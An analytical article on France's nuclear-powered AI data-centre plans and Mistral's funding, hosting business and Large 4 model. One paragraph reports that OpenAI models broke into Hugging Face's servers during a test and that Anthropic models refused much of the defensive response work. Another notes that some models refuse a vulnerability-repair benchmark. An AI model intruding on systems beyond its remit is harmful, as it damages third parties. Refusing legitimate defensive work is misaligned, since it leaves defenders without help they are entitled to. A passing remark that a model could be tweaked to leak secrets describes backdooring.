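The Journal wrote that the nuclear project "rivals the Stargate project in the U.S.", the computing venture backed by OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The comparison was fair in terms of power, since Stargate's first campus, in Texas, was starting with 200 megawatts and had plans for 1.2 gigawatts, compared with 250 megawatts and one gigawatt in France. But the whole Stargate programme was worth $500 billion, more than four times the entire French package. France's pledges were still larger in proportion to its economy, which is about one-ninth the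 size of the American one. Stargate also had OpenAI as both a backer and a user, while Fluidstack's release named no customer for the French site.

### The wait for a grid connection

The main objection to Macron's pitch in the week of the summit was that surplus electricity is of little use to a data centre without a line to carry it. Crellin and Howcroft reported this objection for Reuters in *Connection challenge could hamper nuclear powered France's bid as AI hub*. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, told the summit that a data centre takes less than a year to build, while its transmission lines take about five years. Anj Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, one of Mistral's investors, thought the United States was far ahead in permits and construction. EDF had warned in November 2024 that the one-gigawatt projects it was discussing with three companies could take years.

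EDF responded by offering its own land. It had identified four industrial sites with existing grid connections and about 2 gigawatts of available power, and it planned to choose two more by 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. EDF expected the use of these sites to save several years per project. The government had a list of 35 suitable sites, some of which could take a gigawatt. Fluidstack promised in its release a rapid connection by RTE, the company that runs the high-voltage grid.

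This was a good solution for the first few projects, but 2 gigawatts is only enough for two sites of the size Fluidstack wanted, and later projects would have to queue. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the wait had reached nine years in the most saturated parts of the Paris region, longer than it takes to get permits and build. Part of the delay comes from "phantom" projects, which can hold places in RTE's queue without ever going ahead.

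### Fluidstack leaves for America

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had given up the one-gigawatt project planned for Bosquel, a village in northern France. Baxtel's *Fluidstack*, an entry in a data-centre directory, lists the project as cancelled before construction. The 250 megawatts of Fluidstack computing planned for late 2026 will therefore not be built. The company also left a second site, south of Paris, where it was to supply Mistral with computing.

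Grid access does not seem to have been the reason Fluidstack withdrew. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), summarising the Bloomberg report, notes that RTE had marked Bosquel for a faster connection. France had offered Fluidstack power and land, but the company had meanwhile won large contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. MNI's summary of the Journal's article lists financing and chips as the conditions still to be met, but does not list customers, who turned out to matter at least as much.

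### SoftBank takes over the site

Macron was still making the same argument at a nuclear energy summit near Paris on 10 March 2026, eight days before Bloomberg reported Fluidstack's exit. He said France could open data centres because it had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before (Reuters, *France to harness nuclear power for AI data centre, says Macron*, 2026). His advisers called the AI effort "Project Marengo", after a battle that Napoleon won in 1800.

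The biggest result came at the end of May at Choose France, Macron's annual summit for foreign investors, where SoftBank announced that it would invest up to €75 billion in 5 gigawatts of data centres. The first phase is to provide 3.1 gigawatts at Dunkirk, Bouchain and Bosquel by 2031, for €45 billion (SoftBank Group, 2026). SoftBank Group will develop the one-gigawatt Bosquel campus with the company Sesterce, on the site that Fluidstack left.

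The remaining €30 billion is for a second phase that webhosting.today (2026) describes as conditional. The Journal's headline used the smaller number, $52 billion, according to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*, and that was the better choice.

Even €45 billion is hard to compare with the pledges of 2025. It is about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, roughly a third of Sacra's estimate for Fluidstack's site. SoftBank's figure most likely covers buildings, power and cooling but excludes most of the chips, which tenants would buy. If so, the full cost of fitting out all 5 gigawatts would be nearer to €200 billion.

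SoftBank may not be able to raise its own share. The rating agency S&P put the group on a negative outlook in March 2026, when it had already promised OpenAI another $30 billion for the year. In November SoftBank reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion, more than half of it from power-generation equipment. It had put down deposits on gas turbines for future AI data centres, according to Begeek's *Le boom de l'IA piège SoftBank dans un investissement colossal* (2026). The loss is a decent argument for building where the grid already has spare power, but it leaves SoftBank with less money to do so. The French plan still advanced that month. SoftBank won fast-track status for a 1.3-gigawatt project in France, according to 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a one-line newswire report.

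### What existed by late 2026

Of the large sites, Nebius's data centre at Béthune, near Lille, was the closest to opening, ahead of the site Macron showcased in 2025. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that the Dutch cloud company expected to open it at the end of 2026 and had just raised another €250 million for it.

| Site | Developer or funders | Planned power | Announced cost | Last reported state |
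|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosquel, first plan | Fluidstack | 1 GW | €10 billion at first | Dropped before construction, March 2026 |
| Dunkirk, Bouchain, Bosquel | SoftBank, with Sesterce at Bosquel | 3.1 GW | €45 billion | Planned for 2031 |
| Fouju | MGX, France's state investment bank, Mistral, Nvidia | 3 GW, up from 1 GW or so | €50 billion | Information meetings for residents, June 2026 |
| Escaudain | Data4 | 700 MW | €5 billion | Launch confirmed, June 2026 |
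| Béthune | Nebius | – | €8 billion | Due to open at the end of 2026 |

Fouju is the site of the Emirati-backed campus from the 2025 summit. The village has 650 people, and the regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The Escaudain figures come from Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*.

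The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, counted 5 gigawatts of planned data centres at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 in October 2026. At full power, 21 gigawatts would use about 184 terawatt-hours a year, twice France's recent annual electricity exports. Developers will not build all of it, and data centres rarely run at full power, but France can no longer assume its surplus will supply every project. French companies hold only 9% of the reserved capacity, according to Breizh-Info's report on the think tank's findings, *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026).

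That low share is awkward for a policy that Macron defends in the name of sovereignty. A data centre in France is subject to French law and cannot be moved abroad, but a foreign developer can leave before construction, as Fluidstack did. The new sites will also probably depend on American chips and cloud services, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg article from June. The same article reports, though, that OpenAI had paused a data centre in Britain because of energy costs and regulation, so French electricity does give the country an edge over its neighbours.

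Macron cannot stand again in 2027, four years before SoftBank's first phase is due to finish. Sylvain Bersinger, an economist in Paris, told Bloomberg that many of Macron's likely successors will claim to be abandoning his legacy. His plans for data centres may survive better than most of that legacy. The right-wing National Rally, which polls suggest will reach the presidential run-off, has backed measures to speed up data centre construction. However, investors are unsure how the party would treat foreign capital if it took office.

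## Selling independence from American AI: the articles of June 2025 to May 2026

While Macron courted foreign developers, Mistral was planning its own data centre. In June 2025 Schechner reported in the Journal that the centre would draw 40 megawatts, a twenty-fifth of the power in Fluidstack's plan, and hold 18,000 Nvidia chips. It was still a big step for a company that had begun by giving models away, and it needed customers.

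Schechner attributed the demand to distrust of Washington. At Macron's AI summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told leaders that the United States meant to keep its lead in AI and warned them against tightening rules on American technology companies. After that, a European firm that relied on an American model could reasonably worry that Washington might use its access as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

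Schechner reported that Mistral's revenue was on pace for more than $100 million a year. Such figures normally project recent sales over twelve months, so the company had not necessarily earned that much yet. He also reported that Macron was telephoning French companies to win customers for Mistral. Large French companies often need the state's goodwill and may find a call from the president hard to refuse, so some early contracts may have resulted more from Macron's persistence than from fear of Washington.

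Macron cannot account for all of Mistral's sales, though. Nolan (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, that around 40% of the company's revenue comes from the United States and other places outside Europe. The American customers may just want a model they can alter and keep on their own machines, since they are presumably not buying protection from their own government.

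### Charging for a model that anyone can download

Mistral's customers pay for the services and hardware that support its models, since they can download the open weights without paying. Most run the models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to Mistral (2026).

A bank that wants an assistant for its staff, for example, first has to run the model on its own servers and connect it to its documents without letting any of them leave the bank. Mistral sells software and engineering help for this. The bank may then want a version that knows its products and procedures, which Mistral provides by training the model further on the bank's material. Once thousands of employees rely on the assistant, a breakdown is expensive, so the bank will pay for support and guaranteed availability. If it runs short of chips, it can use Mistral's, either paying by the token or reserving capacity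 for years.

Renting out computing matters more as models grow. Mistral 7B can run on a good laptop, but Mistral Large 4, the flagship of October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up more than a terabyte of memory, so the weights are of little use to anyone without a server full of AI chips. Mistral charges $0.70 for every million tokens a customer sends to the model and $2.10 for every million it produces, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

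Mistral has also dealt with a weakness of its early models, which any cloud company could resell without paying. Large 4's custom licence allows free commercial use, but a company that offers the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Maier considers this a reasonable business choice, but not strictly open source. Large 4 is less open than Mistral 7B was, and the change probably makes it easier for Mistral to keep publishing the weights of its best models.

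In August 2026 Mistral began offering GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its platform. Customers can therefore buy European hosting from Mistral without using a European model. Two months later Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models and argued that a developer could tweak one to leak secrets. His warning also applies to GLM-5.2 as Mistral offers it, because hosting a model in Europe makes leaks easier to prevent but does not remove whatever someone may have trained into its weights.

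### ASML's stake and the "order of magnitude"

The second article, from September 2025, covered ASML's investment of €1.3 billion for 11% of Mistral, at a valuation near $14 billion. The figures agree with the announcement by ASML (2025), which describes the stake as about 11% "on a fully diluted basis", meaning that it also counts shares that employees and others have a right to claim later. The valuation follows from the other two numbers:

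$$\frac{€1.3\ \text{billion}}{0.11} \approx €11.8\ \text{billion}$$

At the exchange rate of the time, this valuation was just under $14 billion. That was up to 140 times the yearly revenue Schechner had reported in June, so investors were paying for future growth.

ASML was also becoming a partner and planned to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. Its chief financial officer took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, an advisory role. An investor that is also a customer knows more about the company than most investors do, but it also has a reason to be generous. ASML did not disclose how much it would spend on Mistral's services, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the €1.3 billion may later appear in Mistral's accounts as sales.

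Schechner wrote that Mistral trailed its American rivals "by an order of magnitude", or a factor of about ten. By the article's figures, Anthropic's valuation was about 13 times Mistral's and its latest funding round about 6.5 times as large, so the phrase fairly describes the financial gap between them. It understates the gap with OpenAI, which was worth even more than Anthropic.

The smaller ratio is probably more useful, because a laboratory can spend only the cash it raises, while a valuation reflects what investors hope for. Neither number measures the quality of the models, which need not be proportional to funding.

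### The cost of staying in the race

By May 2026, when the third article appeared, Mensch saw the scale of investment as the main obstacle to European independence. That month he told the French National Assembly that Europe had roughly two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". Mensch sells European infrastructure, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. But his emphasis on investment was quite a change from 2024, when he promised to run the most capital-efficient AI company in the world.

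Mistral's fundraising shows the change. It raised €490 million in 2023, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 (including ASML's share) and €3 billion in September 2026. In total, it has raised almost €5.8 billion, about twelve times what it had raised when the first profile came out.

Curiously, the training runs themselves may have stayed cheap. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That gives

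$$4{,}000\ \text{chips} \times 60\ \text{days} \times 24\ \text{hours} \approx 5.8\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

If an hour on such a chip costs $3 to $5, the main run cost between $17 million and $29 million, close to the $22 million figure that Mensch gave for the first Mistral Large. The estimate excludes the three further weeks of training after the preview. Even so, it suggests that Mensch was broadly right about training but underestimated what else the company would need. Most of the new money has to pay for research, staff and data centres that serve customers.

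The May article also described deals with Airbus and BMW. Both companies want to keep their designs confidential, which makes them natural buyers of private deployment. An aircraft maker's caution about foreign suppliers is better evidence of demand than a president's phone calls, although Airbus had already been Mistral's ally in the campaign to delay the AI Act.

Schechner also reported Mensch's defence of Mistral's military work. In part of that defence, Mensch told the National Assembly that letting foreign models become enmeshed in France's armed forces would create an "irreparable" dependency. This is a strong argument for an army, because a supplier's government could withdraw a model during a crisis in which the two countries disagreed. It does not answer the separate objection that armed forces should not hand certain decisions to AI at all, which applies to French and American models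 alike.

### Nearly three weeks without Anthropic's best models

In June 2026, a month after Mensch's warning, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, the risk that Washington would cut Europeans off from a leading model had been hypothetical. European companies and governments had been trying to get Mythos because it could find software weaknesses for defenders to repair. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

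Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". Stock later said "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Both men work for Mistral, and neither gave sales figures from before and after June. The suspension very likely helped Mistral, but nobody has shown by how much.

When Mistral announced its new hosting services in August, five executives endorsed them. One runs ASML, a large Mistral shareholder, and another runs Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution. The other three are from the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the software company Factory. Their endorsements are better evidence of commercial interest, but none of the three mentions the June suspension.

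Customers who want a model that nobody can withdraw also have options outside France. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. The case supports Mistral's argument for open weights, though Hugging Face used a Chinese company's model rather than Mistral's.

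### Samsung's round and the gigawatt plan

South Korea's Samsung Electronics led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) says the round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, to more than €21 billion. That valuation includes the new cash, so the round's investors bought about 14% of the company. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever raised by a European technology company and says Mistral serves more than 125 large businesses.

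Mistral plans to have up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. In June 2026 it expected to have 50 megawatts of its own that summer, so reaching a gigawatt would take a twentyfold increase in about four years. A gigawatt could cost €42 billion including chips, based on Sacra's estimate for Fluidstack's French site. The entire Samsung round would pay for about 7% of that.

Mistral hopes to close much of the gap with advance commitments from customers. It is gathering a group of companies that will each commit to several years of computing, in what it calls European Compute Units, which they can later spend on any of its computing products. Fluidstack never announced any customers signed up in advance for Bosquel. But Mistral has not published the size of the commitments, and "up to" one gigawatt could turn out to be a lot less.

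### American investors and Nvidia chips

Critics can fairly question how independent Mistral is. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Salesforce's venture arm all put more money into the Samsung round, and funds managed by BlackRock joined for the first time. Mistral's data centres run on Nvidia chips, and the company has expanded its partnership with Microsoft.

Mistral's reliance on American chips is probably a bigger worry than its American shareholders. Those shareholders are minority investors, alongside ASML, Samsung, France's state investment bank and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and they cannot switch off a model on a customer's server. But the US government can restrict exports of Nvidia's products just as it restricted Anthropic's, and Mistral has no European supplier to turn to.

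Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and technology chief, conceded at a conference in June that, for advanced AI chips, "there is no equivalent in Europe" today (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He said Mistral's aim for now was "getting control where we can", and he thought it too early for the company to design a chip. He also said the business was "not really about not being American". In his view, customers see a European supplier as more neutral, and Mistral wants to be a global company.

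This honest reply narrows the claim. If sovereign AI means that no foreigner can cut a customer off, a bank running Large 4 on its own machines has it for as long as those machines last. Mistral's existing chips will also keep working. But an American ban on new chips would stop Mistral from replacing them, building most of its planned gigawatt of capacity and training much larger models. Customers are therefore protected against a sudden cut-off like the one in June, but much less against a long one.

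Mistral lets customers choose whether it processes their data in Europe or the United States, but allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Customers who need strict guarantees about where their data is processed would do better to run the model themselves.

### Mistral Large 4 against its rivals

None of this helps much if the models are poor, and for most of 2026 Mistral's were well behind. Mistral built Large 4 to catch up. It is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral, but much bigger. For each token, the router picks 4 of 128 experts, and the model uses about 49 billion of its parameters. If each chip performed $5 \times 10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, training took between $1 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which would put Large 4 at or above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

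A preview of Mistral's Large 4 appeared on 6 October. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, gave it 38 points on its Intelligence Index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that this was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but that open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

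Three weeks later Artificial Analysis revised the index so that 60% of it came from tests that were private or had secret answers. The preview fell to 25 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an ActuIA article. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. One likely reason is that their developers had, deliberately or not, trained them on material close to the public tests. The new tests may also be harder in ways that lower weaker models' scores most.

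Mistral published the weights of an improved version on 29 October. Artificial Analysis gives it 26 points, against 5 for the earlier Mistral Medium 3.5. The table compares it with its rivals. Except for the Intelligence Index, the scores for Large 4 and the Chinese models come from Mistral's release post, which relies partly on outside tests.

| Test | Large 4 | A leading Chinese open model | A leading American closed model |
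|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (nine tests of knowledge and practical work) | 26 | – | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Coding Agent Index (whole software tasks) | 48% | about the same (GLM-5.3) | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough for a project to accept) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | – |
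| Cyber Index (finding and repairing weaknesses) | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | – |

Large 4 is about level with the best Chinese open models at writing software, which is an achievement for a company that trained it on a 10-megawatt cluster. The leads of a point or less mean little. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

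The cybersecurity claims are weaker. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular", but two Chinese open models rank above it in Mistral's own chart. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing a known weakness. Maier points out that several American models score near zero on it because they refuse the task. The result therefore does not show that Large 4 is more skilful than those models, though a defender may well care more about getting an answer than about why another model gave none.

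Artificial Analysis found that the preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The cost has since fallen from $4.21 to $2.06 per task, but Large 4 is probably still more expensive than some of those models.

Mistral presents Large 4 as the best open model built in the West. That claim may already be out of date. A later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, places Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fourth among open-weight models, behind three Chinese ones, and does not list Large 4 among the leaders.
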